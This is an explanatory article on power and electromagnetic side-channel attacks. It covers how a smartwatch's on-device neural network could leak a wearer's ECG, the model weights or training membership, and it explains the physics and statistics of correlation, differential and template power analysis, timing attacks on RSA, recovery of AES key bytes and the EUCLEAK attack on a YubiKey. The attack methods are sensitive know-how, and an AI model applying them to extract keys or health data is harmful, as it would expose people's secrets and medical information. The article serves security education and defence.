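# How a smartwatch's power consumption can leak private health data during neural network inference

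## What a health-tracking watch computes and what an attacker could want

A health-tracking smartwatch measures its wearer's heart and movements and may pass the measurements to a neural network, a program made of layers of simple arithmetic that uses numbers learned from many examples. Running a trained network on new input is called inference. If inference happens on the watch, the raw measurements don't have to be sent to a company's servers. But every operation uses a little electricity, and the amount varies slightly with the numbers being processed. Someone who records the power draw in enough detail may be able to work out those numbers, and from them the state of the wearer's heart.

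A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that unintentionally reveals something about the data. Saurav Maji, who studied the problem as a graduate student at MIT, compares it to a film burglar listening to the clicks of a safe's lock while turning the dial. The clicks are a by-product of the mechanism, but the burglar can use them to work out which way to turn. An attacker can use a watch's supply current in the same way to learn about the data the watch is processing.

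Maji's comparison appeared in *Toward a stronger defense of personal data*, an MIT News article from February 2022 about a chip that resists such attacks (Zewe, 2022). The article also made the smartwatch scenario widely known. In this scenario, a heart attack patient, recently home from hospital, uses a smartwatch to monitor his electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical signal of the heart. While the watch's neural network processes the signal, an attacker monitors the watch's power consumption and extracts private information. The scenario is hypothetical, as the article describes what an attacker "could" do and names no patient or watch that had lost data this way.

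Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) had already used a similar scenario in *Leaky Nets*, explaining their attack with the example of a fitness tracker that runs an ECG-classifying network. They ran their experiments on microcontrollers (small, cheap processors with memory on the same chip), not on a tracker, and the inputs they recovered were pictures, including handwritten digits, a dog and a red car.

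### One heartbeat through the watch

To take an ECG on an Apple Watch, the wearer rests a finger of the opposite hand on the watch's crown for 30 seconds (Apple, 2020). An electrode in the crown touches the fingertip and another on the back of the watch touches the wrist, which closes a circuit through the body. The resulting waveform resembles Lead I, one of the twelve views of the heart in a standard hospital ECG.

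The voltage is continuous, but a processor works with numbers, so an analog-to-digital converter measures the voltage many times a second and turns each measurement into a number, called a sample. A widely used research database of abnormal heart rhythms has 360 samples a second, so a 30-second recording at that rate contains 10,800 samples. In another MIT article, Zewe reported that an attacker could measure the converter's supply current and use machine learning to reconstruct its output, so the data could leak before any neural network processed it.

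A conventional program then goes through four stages, according to *Toward Energy-Efficient and Low-Power Arrhythmia Detection for Wearable Devices* (2026): signal processing, division into heartbeats, feature extraction, and classification. A deep neural network can learn the useful features directly from the ECG data, so the last two stages merge. Such networks now fit on very small chips. *ArrythML* (2026) splits the signal by the interval between successive R peaks, the tall spikes of the ECG, and feeds the segments to networks that use low-precision numbers. Its evaluation on a microcontroller used about 95,000 segments. *Real-Time Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification Using TinyML on Ultra-Low-Cost Microcontrollers* runs the whole process, from acquisition to display, on a standalone system built around an 8-bit microcontroller.

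Those are research systems, and it is harder to establish what commercial watches run. Apple's 2020 paper calls the ECG classifier only "a proprietary algorithm", which may or may not mean a neural network. The evidence is firmer for features that use the pulse sensor, which shines green light into the wrist to measure changes in blood volume (photoplethysmography). According to a 2021 regulatory summary reproduced by the medical-device software firm Innolitics, the Apple Watch's irregular-rhythm notifications use a convolutional neural network, and the rhythm classification runs in the watch app.

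For its hypertension feature, Apple (2025) reports that the watch collects 60 seconds of pulse signal about every two hours, using its motion sensor to check that the wearer is sitting still. A deep-learning model reduces the filtered signal to a set of features, and linear models turn these into a risk score. The average score over 30 days determines whether the wearer gets a notification. The watch calculates each score and the iPhone aggregates them, according to clearance documents from the FDA (2025), the US medical-device regulator. A recording of the watch's power consumption during inference would therefore cover the processing of the pulse signal and the calculation of each score, but not the decision whether to notify.

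### The arithmetic inside a layer

The basic unit of all these networks is the neuron, which in this setting is a short piece of arithmetic. A neuron takes several inputs, multiplies each by a learned number called a weight, and adds up the products together with one more learned number, the bias:

sum = (input₁ × weight₁) + (input₂ × weight₂) + … + bias

The chip usually computes this sum one term at a time. It multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total, a step called multiply-accumulate. The neuron then applies an activation function to the final total. A common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

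Suppose a neuron receives three neighbouring ECG samples and has weights of −1, 2 and −1 and a bias of −4. The table shows its calculation for a small peak (samples 3, 12 and 5) and a flat stretch (samples 4, 4 and 4).

| Step | Running sum, peak | Running sum, flat stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the bias | −4 | −4 |
| Add first sample × −1 | −4 − 3 = −7 | −4 − 4 = −8 |
| Add second sample × 2 | −7 + 24 = 17 | −8 + 8 = 0 |
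| Add third sample × −1 | 17 − 5 = 12 | 0 − 4 = −4 |
| After ReLU | 12 | 0 |

With these weights the neuron works as a crude peak detector. In a convolutional network the chip slides the same three weights along the recording, so it multiplies each sample (except those at the ends) three times. With sixteen sets of weights, it would multiply each sample 48 times. Neurons in the next layer combine the outputs into larger patterns, perhaps the shape of a beat or the spacing between beats. The last layer typically has one neuron for each possible answer, and the device reports the answer whose neuron has the largest sum.

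The first layer is the natural target for an attacker who wants the signal because, as Maji and colleagues point out, the sensor data go straight into it. In the example, the multiplier receives the samples 3, 12 and 5 unchanged. The next layer receives only the number 12, which the samples 5, 12 and 3 would also have produced. Any perfectly flat stretch gives zero, whatever its level. A real layer has many neurons with different weights, and their combined outputs may still determine much of the signal, but an attacker who measures those outputs must also undo the arithmetic that produced them. In a product like Apple's, which filters the sensor's readings first, the first layer receives a cleaned-up signal instead of the raw readings. This does little to protect the wearer, since the cleaned-up signal is the one the network classifies.

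### Four things that could leak

An attacker interested in the wearer would gain the most from the input signal. *I Know What You See* (2018) gave an early demonstration that inputs can be recovered, reconstructing images of handwritten digits from the power traces of a neural network running on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A trace is a recording of power draw, or of electromagnetic emission, over time while the chip computes. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker who already knows a network's design could recover its input from a single measurement.

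Some attackers would want only the network's conclusion. The first version of Apple's ECG app classified a recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that is a leading cause of stroke) or inconclusive. An insurer or employer with bad intentions might care only about which of those three results the network gave, and not about 10,800 samples. Such an attacker has far less to learn. They may also have less to measure, because picking the largest of three sums takes only two comparisons.

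The weights matter first to the manufacturer. Apple developed its hypertension algorithm with data from more than 100,000 study participants, and a competitor who could read the weights off the chip would have much of the result without running the studies. An attacker could also steal the network's architecture, meaning the number and kind of its layers. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that power and electromagnetic signals can reveal architecture, parameters and input data. Maji and colleagues also worry that a medical model fitted to one patient contains private information about that patient.

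Stolen weights can also help an attacker recover the wearer's signal. Maji and colleagues point out that the 2018 attack on handwritten digits assumed complete knowledge of the first layer's parameters. That knowledge may be easier to get than it sounds for a mass-market watch. Apple locked the hypertension algorithm after development, so it does not keep learning from each wearer. Watches with the same software version presumably carry the same weights, so an attacker could buy one and study its weights.

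Finally, an attacker could want to learn whether a particular person's record was in the network's training data, even though that person may never have worn the watch. If the network was trained only on records from a heart clinic's patients, anyone whose record was in the training data must have been a patient there. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) inferred membership from power traces without seeing the network's output, but they tested image-classifying networks on two microcontroller platforms, not networks trained on health records and running on a watch.

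### Why an ECG is sensitive

An ECG shows disease, but it also carries features of the individual heart, which have received less protection. According to *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI*, ECG data do not count as protected health information, and several collections are public on the reasoning that nobody is likely to link them to names. Yet researchers have reported recognising people by their ECGs since 2001.

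The largest recent test suggests the reasoning is weak. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, worked with 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 hospital patients. They trained a network to place two ECGs from the same person close together and ECGs from different people far apart. Then they gave it one ECG from a known person and a pool containing exactly one other ECG from that person.

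The network picked the right ECG 79.2% of the time from a pool of 100, and 40.0% of the time from a pool of 20,000, where guessing would succeed 0.005% of the time. Adding the person's sex and age to the nearest decade raised the 40.0% to 54.7%. The method's confidence was also a partial guide to its accuracy. In about half of the trials with 100 ECGs, its confidence passed a threshold above which it was right at least 97% of the time.

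These were twelve-lead hospital recordings, whereas a watch records one lead through dry electrodes, so the percentages do not apply directly to watches. The test also guaranteed that the person was in the pool. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, removed that guarantee by including strangers. Their main reported accuracy is 85%, but it was 74% in the case they consider realistic, where the attacker has partial knowledge. At their best confidence setting, the method misidentified 15.6% of the strangers as known people. The sample was small, just over 100 people from five public databases that differed in recording equipment and illnesses, so the network may have learned differences between the databases as well as between people's hearts. Macierzanka and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence because it comes from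 a single hospital's records.

An attacker who is close enough to a watch to measure its power will usually know whose watch it is, so a recovered ECG would usually have a name attached. The attacker could match that ECG to an "anonymous" research record of the same person and learn any diagnoses the record contains. The person can't replace their heartbeat as they could a leaked password, although Macierzanka and colleagues found that two ECGs from one person grow less alike as the time between them increases. Both studies used ECGs. Wang and colleagues leave the optical pulse signal, the one most clearly tied to neural networks on commercial watches, to future work.

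### Why local processing and encryption leave the channel open

Designers of wearables often present on-device inference as a privacy measure. *Neural Architecture Search-Based ECG Classification for Low-Power Edge Deployment* (Li, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a wearable that classifies the ECG itself and sends only summaries of anomalies to the phone over Bluetooth. The paper lists a lower privacy risk than with continuous transmission of the raw signal among the benefits. This design does reduce the risk from an eavesdropper on the radio link or a breach of a company's servers. It does not protect against someone measuring the device, and in one respect it increases that risk, because the sensitive computation now runs on an object that a person can lose, lend or send in for repair instead of in a guarded data centre. Sanjaya and Mishra note more generally that on-device inference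 does not inherently guarantee privacy.

Encryption has a similar gap. It protects samples in storage and during radio transmission by turning them into numbers that are meaningless without a key. But the neuron in the example has to multiply 12 by 2, and an ordinary multiplier cannot produce a useful result from the encrypted form of 12. The chip must therefore decrypt the value first, and the plain 12 can then affect the power draw as it moves through the circuits. The same is true of weights that the manufacturer keeps encrypted in memory. Hiding the result from the screen does not help either, because the chip still does the arithmetic that produces it.

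Some methods can compute on data without exposing the plain values. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, but MIT News describes the chip area and power it needs as huge, which is a serious obstacle in a battery-powered watch. The MIT chip instead splits the data into random parts, which the network processes separately.

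## Why a chip's power draw depends on its data, and how it is measured

A processor represents numbers as voltages on wires. An ECG sample of 12, for example, is 00001100 on eight wires, with two at the supply voltage, which stands for 1, and six at zero volts, which stands for 0. When the next sample replaces it, only the wires whose bits differ change voltage. Changing a wire's voltage takes energy, so the chip's power draw depends on the data it processes.

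### The energy to switch one wire

Almost all digital chips use CMOS circuits, which use pairs of transistors as switches. The simplest is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. One of its transistors connects the output wire to the supply, the other connects it to ground, and the input voltage determines which of them conducts. The output wire and the control terminals (gates) of the transistors it leads to have a small capacitance, so their voltage rises only as they fill with charge. *Introduction to Differential Power Analysis With Correlation Coefficients* (Buček and Novotný, 2014) explains that when the transistor connected to the supply turns on, current flows from the supply until the wire reaches the supply voltage, and then stops.

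Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V takes a charge of C × V. The supply delivers that charge at voltage V, so it provides C × V² of energy. Half of this energy is stored on the wire and the other half turns to heat in the transistor. When the wire returns to 0, the lower transistor drains the stored charge to ground and the supply delivers no energy. With a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and a supply of 1 volt, each rise draws 10 femtojoules, a hundred-trillionth of a joule.

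The C × V² rule leaves out two smaller currents. Both transistors of a pair conduct briefly while they switch, which lets some current run straight from supply to ground. A small static current also flows when nothing switches. Buček and Novotný neglect it but warn that it grows as transistors shrink.

A processor moves 8 or 32 bits at once over a bus, a set of long shared wires that have more capacitance than short ones and so use more energy when they switch. Their combined effect is easier to detect than one wire's 10 femtojoules, which are too small to see in a single recording of a whole chip. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) reports that even a single transistor's effect on a large device shows up as a weak correlation over many recordings.

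### Counting bits

An attacker rarely knows the capacitance of each wire, so attackers usually just count bits. The Hamming weight of a binary number is how many of its bits are 1. The Hamming distance between two numbers is how many positions differ. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, uses these two bytes as examples:

| | Bits | Number of 1s |
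|---|---|---|
| First byte | 10110010 | 4 |
| Second byte | 11011001 | 5 |
| Positions that differ | 01101011 | 5 |

If a register (a small store inside the processor) holds the first byte and the chip overwrites it with the second, five bits flip, so the Hamming distance is the right count. If the two bytes instead travel over a bus that the chip resets to zero before each transfer (pre-charging), the first byte raises four wires and the second raises five, whatever came before, so the Hamming weight is the right count. In the table, the Hamming distance and the second byte's Hamming weight are both five only by coincidence.

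In 2004 Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model*, put both cases into one formula:

W = a × HD(D, R) + b

Here W is the power, D the new value, R the value it replaces, HD the Hamming distance, a the power per flipped bit and b the rest of the power. If R is zero, the distance equals the Hamming weight of D. On one 8-bit chip, R was sometimes an address rather than data. The bus carried a byte's address, then the byte, then the code of the next instruction, so the power depended on how many bits differed between each value and the one before it.

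The same counting works for the neuron in the earlier example, which output 12 for a small peak (samples 3, 12 and 5) and 0 for a flat stretch. Assume the processor keeps the neuron's running sum in an 8-bit register and follows the common convention of storing −1 as 11111111, −2 as 11111110 and so on.

| Step | Peak | Bits flipped | Flat stretch | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product | −4 to −7 | 2 | −4 to −8 | 1 |
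| Second product | −7 to 17 | 4 | −8 to 0 | 5 |
| Third product | 17 to 12 | 4 | 0 to −4 | 6 |

The two heart signals produce different power patterns even though the chip runs the same instructions. Changing a 32-bit register from −8 to 0 would flip 29 bits, because a small negative number starts with a long row of 1s. A running sum that crosses zero is therefore especially visible in the power measurements.

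Counting bits also loses information. The samples 3, 12 and 5 all have a Hamming weight of 2, as do 25 other byte values, so on a pre-charged bus an attacker could not distinguish them even with a perfect measurement. The multiplications can help the attacker separate some of these values. Multiplying the three samples by 3 gives 9, 36 and 15, and 15 has four 1 bits while 9 and 36 have two.

Both counts treat every bit as equal, but Kocher and colleagues report that on real chips some bits leak much more than others, and a change from 0 to 1 can leak differently from a change from 1 to 0. On one FPGA test board, writing a zero byte took noticeably less power than average, and writing a byte identical to the old one took even less. In their experience, the Hamming models are a reasonable approximation for software on some 8-bit microcontrollers and a poorer one for larger processors. For dedicated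 hardware, *Backing the Wrong Horse* (2025) favours the Hamming distance but notes that it assumes each flipped bit contributes equally. An attacker with a poor model can still attack the chip, but needs more measurements or has to learn the chip's real behaviour from a copy.

### Signal and noise

At any one instant, the measured power is a sum of three parts:

P = P(data) + P(constant) + P(noise)

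The data part varies with the numbers being processed. The constant part is the same in every run and includes the cost of the instruction itself, as long as the same instruction runs at that instant each time. The noise varies for reasons unrelated to the data of interest, such as random electrical fluctuations and activity elsewhere on the chip. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two parts that vary:

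SNR = variance of P(data) / variance of P(noise)

The constant part drops out because it has no variance. A power-hungry chip can leak little, and a frugal one can leak a lot.

Mooney (2025), in *Power Analysis Part I*, a university lecture, goes through an unusually clear measurement from the standard textbook, *Power Analysis Attacks* by Mangard, Oswald and Popp. A simple microcontroller loaded one byte from memory while an oscilloscope recorded a voltage proportional to the supply current. In 10,000 repetitions with the same byte, the readings varied with a standard deviation of 1.63 millivolts, all of it noise. The experimenters then loaded each of the 256 possible bytes 200 times. The readings formed nine groups, one for each Hamming weight from 0 to 8, with averages running from 111.9 to 159.6 millivolts. Neighbouring groups lay about 6 millivolts apart, so a single reading was usually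 enough to tell a byte's Hamming weight. (This chip pre-charges its bus to 1 instead of 0, so a byte of eight 1s takes the least power.)

For random bytes, those nine averages have a variance of about 61 square millivolts. The noise has a variance of about 2.7, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 23. If an attacker using the same recordings can predict only one of the eight bits, the other seven count as noise. The noise variance then rises to about 57, and the ratio drops to roughly 0.13.

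### How many traces an attacker needs

To test a guess about a secret number, an attacker can predict the Hamming weight or distance that the guess implies for each trace and then compute the correlation r between predictions and measurements. With the right guess and an accurate power model, Brier and colleagues' formula gives

r = √(SNR / (1 + SNR))

A guess unrelated to the data should give a correlation of zero, but over a small number of traces chance alone can produce a sizeable one. The standard estimate of the number of traces that separates a right guess from a wrong one is

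n = 3 + 8 × (z / ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)))²

The formula uses the fact that if r is the correlation measured over n traces, the quantity ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) has a variance of about 1/(n − 3). The difference in this quantity between the right guess and a wrong one has twice that variance, and the formula requires the difference to be z standard deviations. With the usual choice, z = 3.719, a given wrong guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out ahead. A secret byte has 255 wrong guesses, so the chance that any of them comes out ahead is at most about 2.5%.

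| Signal-to-noise ratio | Correlation r | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 (whole byte, textbook chip) | 0.98 | 9 |
| 0.13 (one bit, same chip) | 0.34 | about 225 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 2,750 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | about 277,000 |

For small correlations, the formula is close to 28 / r². This agrees with two rules of thumb from *Power Analysis Attacks*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology (Nagpal, 2024). Halving the correlation quadruples the number of traces needed, and doubling the noise variance doubles it.

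Most published attacks on unprotected chips fall near the top of the table. Buček and Novotný needed only about 30 traces to recover one byte of an encryption key from a small microcontroller, provided they knew exactly when the chip processed that byte. In *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025), a correlation attack on the weights of an unprotected neural network succeeded with a few hundred traces.

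These figures assume that the secret stays the same from trace to trace while other, known data vary. That holds for an encryption key or a network's weights but not for a heartbeat, which happens once. Nagpal suggests repeating the measurement and averaging to reduce random electrical noise, but an attacker can do that only if the device processes the same input again. A single run may still give the attacker many operations on one sample. The earlier example with sixteen sets of weights had 48 such operations. If they counted as independent traces, the formula would require a correlation of about 0.65. Brier and colleagues often saw correlations from 0.6 to above 0.9 on a range of chips, so an attacker could reach 0.65 on a leaky chip but not on a noisy one.

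### Recording the current

The simplest way to record a chip's current is to put a small resistor in its supply line and measure the voltage across it. Maji and colleagues used a 10-ohm resistor in their 2021 experiments, so each milliampere of current produced 10 millivolts. An amplifier enlarged this voltage, and an oscilloscope recorded it 250 million times a second. One of their three processors, the ATmega328P, normally runs at 16 million clock cycles a second on the Arduino Uno board, which would give about 16 samples per cycle.

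Fewer samples can be enough. Nagpal gives one per clock cycle as the minimum. In *Power Analysis Attacks 101*, Brkić recommends five to seven per cycle for an oscilloscope that runs on its own clock, but he used only three in a home-built setup that shared its clock with the target chip. The samples also don't need to be very precise. Kocher and colleagues compare the problem to finding out whether a coin is biased. Each toss gives only heads or tails, but with enough tosses you can measure the bias as precisely as you like. In their experience, the distortions of cheaper laboratory equipment generally aren't a problem.

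The attacker also has to know which part of the recording belongs to which operation. In the laboratory, the chip changes the voltage on a spare pin when the computation starts, which triggers the oscilloscope to begin recording. Maji and colleagues used such signals to mark the beginning and end of the network's computation. A commercial device has no such pin. According to Nagpal, the attacker can instead start recording when the device communicates, or look for a distinctive pattern in the trace. Software can then shift the traces until the same operation lines up in all of them.

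A device with a built-in battery may have no room for a resistor. Kocher and colleagues found that the battery's internal resistance often works instead, because the voltage at its terminals dips slightly whenever the device draws more current. An attacker would still have to reach those terminals, which is difficult on a watch that someone is wearing.

### Electromagnetic emission

Every current produces a magnetic field, and a changing field induces a voltage in a nearby coil of wire. A small coil held over a chip can therefore pick up the same switching currents without touching the circuit. The coil's voltage depends on how fast the current changes rather than how large it is, so sharp bursts of switching stand out. The attacker can analyse the resulting traces with the same statistical methods used for power traces.

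Because the field weakens quickly with distance, a coil close to the chip responds mostly to the currents directly beneath it. This can be an advantage over a resistor in the supply line, which measures the whole chip at once, because the coil can pick up more of the signal from the part that does the multiplying. Kocher and colleagues found magnetic probes effective for larger chips. Maji and colleagues include electromagnetic probes in their fitness-tracker scenario, but they measured only the supply current in their own experiments.

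### What weakens the signal

*Power Analysis Part III* (Mooney, 2025) describes how power analysis becomes harder as processors become more complex. A simple microcontroller executes one instruction at a time, so the power drawn at a given instant can be attributed to a single operation. A processor with a five-stage pipeline can work on five instructions at once, and chips with several cores are harder still to analyse, though it remains possible. Suppose an accelerator performs sixteen independent multiplications simultaneously and the attacker can predict one of them. Even with no electrical noise, the other fifteen limit the signal-to-noise ratio to 1/15 and the correlation to 0.25, so the attack needs about 430 traces.

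Brier and colleagues tested a similar effect on a 32-bit chip by predicting only 4 of the 32 bits. In theory the correlation should have dropped to about 0.26, and they measured about 0.20.

Other components also add noise, and Buček and Novotný list as a defence turning on unrelated circuits, such as an analog-to-digital converter. Maji and colleagues kept converters, communication circuits and other peripherals inactive while their networks ran. They argue that this is realistic because a microcontroller collects its data before running the network. That is plausible for a simple sensor, but less so for a smartwatch, which may keep its screen lit, its radio connected and its pulse sensor sampling during inference.

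Decoupling capacitors weaken the signal in a different way. They store charge next to the chip and supply its brief bursts of current, so the current through a resistor further up the line is much smoother. A 10-ohm resistor and a common 100-nanofarad capacitor between it and the chip together block most variation faster than about 160,000 cycles a second, and at 16 million cycles a second they reduce it about a hundredfold. If the oscilloscope's noise dominates and stays the same, a small correlation also drops about a hundredfold, and detecting it takes about 10,000 times as many traces. Experimenters therefore often remove the capacitors from their test boards. Brkić did so and also increased his resistor to 20 ohms.

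Voltage regulators, which hold the chip's supply voltage steady as the battery runs down, also smooth the signal measured on the battery side. The type common in portable devices delivers charge in pulses, which add their own pattern to the chip's. An attacker can avoid some of this interference by measuring closer to the chip, and Kocher and colleagues add that lowering the input voltage may strain a regulator enough to increase the leakage. Slow variations pass through both capacitors and regulators much more easily than fast ones, so a recording from the battery might show when a network starts and how long it runs, even if it no longer shows individual multiplications.

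## How side-channel attacks on secure hardware work

Most methods for attacking neural networks through their power draw were first developed to attack chips that store cryptographic keys. A bank card, for example, computes with a secret key but never sends it out. The encryption algorithm protects the key from an attacker who sees only the messages going in and out. A side channel such as power draw lets the attacker take measurements during the computation, which the algorithm was not designed to withstand.

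### Timing attacks

Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), showed that the duration of a computation can be enough to find a key. RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method, raises a message y to a secret power and keeps the remainder after division by a public number. A simple program goes through the bits of the secret exponent one by one. It squares the running result at every bit after the first, and also multiplies by y if the bit is 1. This method is called square-and-multiply. With an exponent of 13, or 1101 in binary, it runs as follows:

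| Bit | Operations | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start with y | y |
| 1 | square, multiply | y³ |
| 0 | square | y⁶ |
| 1 | square, multiply | y¹³ |

The total time depends on the number of 1s in the exponent. Kocher's attack recovers the individual bits, because each multiplication also takes slightly longer for some numbers than for others. The attacker records the total time for many known messages. If they know the first few bits of the exponent, they can compute the running result up to that point for every message, and from that the time the next multiplication would take. They subtract this predicted time from each total. The remaining times vary less than the totals if the device did the multiplication, and more if it skipped it, because the subtraction then adds unrelated variation. The attacker now knows one more bit and repeats the procedure for the next.

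Kocher tested this on a 120-megahertz Pentium computer. An exponentiation took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.235 milliseconds. With 250 timings, a correct guess for a pair of exponent bits still beat an incorrect one in 88.5% of the comparisons. The attacker can also detect a wrong guess quickly, because the attacker's running results no longer match the device's and later subtractions stop reducing the variation. The attacker can then go back and correct the error.

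### Simple power analysis

A timing attack gets one measurement from each run, while a power trace contains thousands. In June 1998, Kocher told an internet mailing list that his company had tried power analysis on many smart cards and found all of them vulnerable (Kocher, 1998). The full paper, *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999), reported extracting keys from almost 50 products.

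Their first method, simple power analysis, recovers secrets from visible patterns or durations in one power trace or a few. One of their traces, from a smart card running DES, then the standard American cipher, showed all 16 rounds in which the cipher scrambles its input. A closer view showed the card rotating its key registers once in the second round and twice in the third. At the level of single clock cycles, the card's power draw visibly differed depending on whether the program jumped to another instruction.

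Square-and-multiply is easy to attack with this method if squaring and multiplying look different in the trace. For the exponent 13, the attacker would see square, multiply, square, square, multiply. A square followed by a multiply means the bit is 1, and a square alone means it is 0, so these operations give 101. The exponent starts with a 1 before those bits, which makes it 1101 in binary. The attacker needs only one trace and doesn't need to know the message.

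The 1999 paper describes prevention as fairly simple: programmers should avoid letting a secret determine which instructions run next, although this can make some programs much slower. Kocher had already warned in 1996 that one obvious fix, multiplying at every bit and discarding the unwanted products, does not stop the timing attack, because the time the squarings take still depends on the numbers being squared.

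### Differential power analysis

A program's power consumption depends on the data it processes, even if it always runs the same instructions. The effect is usually too small to see in a single power trace, so differential power analysis uses statistics to detect it across many traces.

In the original attack on DES, Kocher and colleagues chose one bit inside the last round that depends on the known output and on only six bits of the key. For each of the 64 possible values of those six bits, the attacker calculates what the chosen bit would have been in every recorded encryption. The attacker then groups the traces by whether the predicted bit is 1 or 0 and subtracts one group's average trace from the other's. A wrong guess sorts the traces more or less at random, so the difference stays close to zero. With the right guess, the difference has spikes at the moments when the card handled that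 bit.

The parts of the difference unrelated to the bit shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of traces. In one measurement, the bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment. After 10,000 traces, its effect was clear, and the unrelated parts were more than ten times closer to zero. Spikes in the difference also show when the operation happened, so the attacker needs little or no prior knowledge of the program.

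When an attacker sorts power measurements by a single bit, the power used by the chip's other bits remains as noise. In correlation power analysis, the attacker instead predicts the Hamming weight or Hamming distance of the whole value for each guess at the secret, then picks the guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements.

### Finding one byte of an AES key

AES, the cipher that replaced DES, commonly uses a key of 128 bits, or 16 bytes. At the start, the chip combines each byte of the input with one byte of the key by XOR, an operation that gives a 1 wherever the two bytes differ and a 0 wherever they agree. It then looks up the result in a fixed public table, the S-box, which replaces every byte with another:

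value = S-box(input byte XOR key byte)

The attacker knows the input byte and the table, so only the key byte is unknown, and it has 256 possible values. For each possible key byte, the attacker calculates the table's output for every recorded input, counts the 1 bits in each output, and correlates the counts with the power readings.

Suppose the secret byte is 5 and the attacker has five traces. The readings in the table are invented. Each bit set to 1 adds about 6 millivolts to the signal, and the readings include a little noise.

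| Input byte | Reading (mV) | Predicted 1s if key is 5 | If key is 4 | If key is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 107 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 141 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 13 | 113 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 135 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 125 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.999** | **0.92** | **0.30** |

For the first row, 12 XOR 5 is 9, and the S-box replaces 9 with 1, which has a single 1 bit. The right guess has the highest correlation, but the wrong guess of 4 reaches 0.92 by chance because there are only five traces. With more inputs, its correlation would fall. In a real attack, each power trace has many points, and the attacker doesn't know which one corresponds to the S-box lookup. They therefore compute the correlation at every point, and the right guess produces a peak at the moment of the lookup.

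The S-box is designed to give very different outputs for similar inputs, which strengthens the cipher against mathematical attacks. This also helps an attacker who measures power, because a key guess that is wrong by one bit usually predicts quite different readings from the correct key, which makes the wrong guess easier to rule out.

The attacker then repeats the search for each of the other 15 bytes, using the same traces, because every encryption processes all 16. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years. Attacking one byte at a time takes only 16 searches of 256 guesses, or 4,096 guesses in all. A longer key barely helps, since every extra byte multiplies the number of possible keys by 256 but adds only 256 guesses to the attack. The attack requires a value inside the chip that depends on only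 a small piece of the key. The first and last rounds of a cipher contain such values, but in the middle rounds each byte depends on many key bytes.

### Profiling and templates

A profiling attack measures the link between bits and power that the correlation attack assumes. The attacker gets a copy of the target device, runs it with known keys and data, and records its power traces for each value of interest. The average trace for a value and a description of the noise around it form a template. The attacker then records a trace from the target device and looks for the template that fits it best.

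For example, readings from the textbook microcontroller described earlier fell into one group for each Hamming weight. If the groups were evenly spaced, bytes with six 1s would average 123.8 millivolts and bytes with five 129.8. For normally distributed noise, a reading of 124 millivolts would be about 500 times as likely to come from a byte with six 1s as from one with five. Kocher and colleagues reported in 1999 that an automated template method could find DES keys from fewer than 15 traces on most smart cards.

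Full templates require many measurements, as a byte has 256 values. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* describes a cheaper method, the stochastic model, used on AES in an 8-bit microcontroller. It treats the power at one moment as

P = b₀ + b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b₈g₈ + noise

where g₁ to g₈ are the eight bits of the S-box output, and the attacker fits the nine numbers b₀ to b₈ to the traces from the copy. If all eight bits leaked equally, b₁ to b₈ would be the same and the formula would reduce to the Hamming weight. On a real chip they can differ, and the model captures that. The profiling needs only one key, because the power depends on the input and key only through their XOR, so varying the input is enough.

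How well profiling works depends on how closely the attacker's copy of the device resembles the target. Anyone can buy a close copy of a mass-market device, and the manufacturer can do little to prevent this.

### EUCLEAK

The chips in bank cards, passports and login keys are called secure elements. To certify them, specialist laboratories test them with side-channel attacks. Thomas Roche of NinjaLab, a French security company, nevertheless extracted secret keys from a YubiKey 5Ci, a small USB device for logging in to online accounts (*EUCLEAK*, September 2024). Its secure element comes from Infineon, one of the largest makers of such chips.

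When someone logs in, the website sends a challenge and the YubiKey signs it with a private key, using a method called ECDSA. The main part of the signature is

s = (h + r × d) / k

where d is the private key, h is calculated from the message, r is the other part of the signature, and k is a random number that the chip generates afresh for each signature. (All arithmetic is modulo a large public number N, so "dividing by k" means multiplying by the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k.) An attacker who learns k for just one signature can turn the formula around to get d = (s × k − h) / r.

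To find the inverse of k, Infineon's software used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides N by k, then k by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. With the toy values N = 17 and k = 5, the steps are 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, then 5 = 2 × 2 + 1, then 2 = 2 × 1 + 0. Someone who knows N and the quotients 3, 2 and 2 can run the steps backwards and recover k, since 17/5 = 3 + 1/(2 + 1/2). The flaw was that the duration of each step on the Infineon chip depended on the numbers in it. These durations narrowed down the quotients enough for a computer search to determine them.

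As a countermeasure, Infineon's chip multiplied k by a random number before inverting it, so the attack recovered only the product. But the random number was just 32 bits long, with at most about four billion possible values, and Roche could find the right one in seconds.

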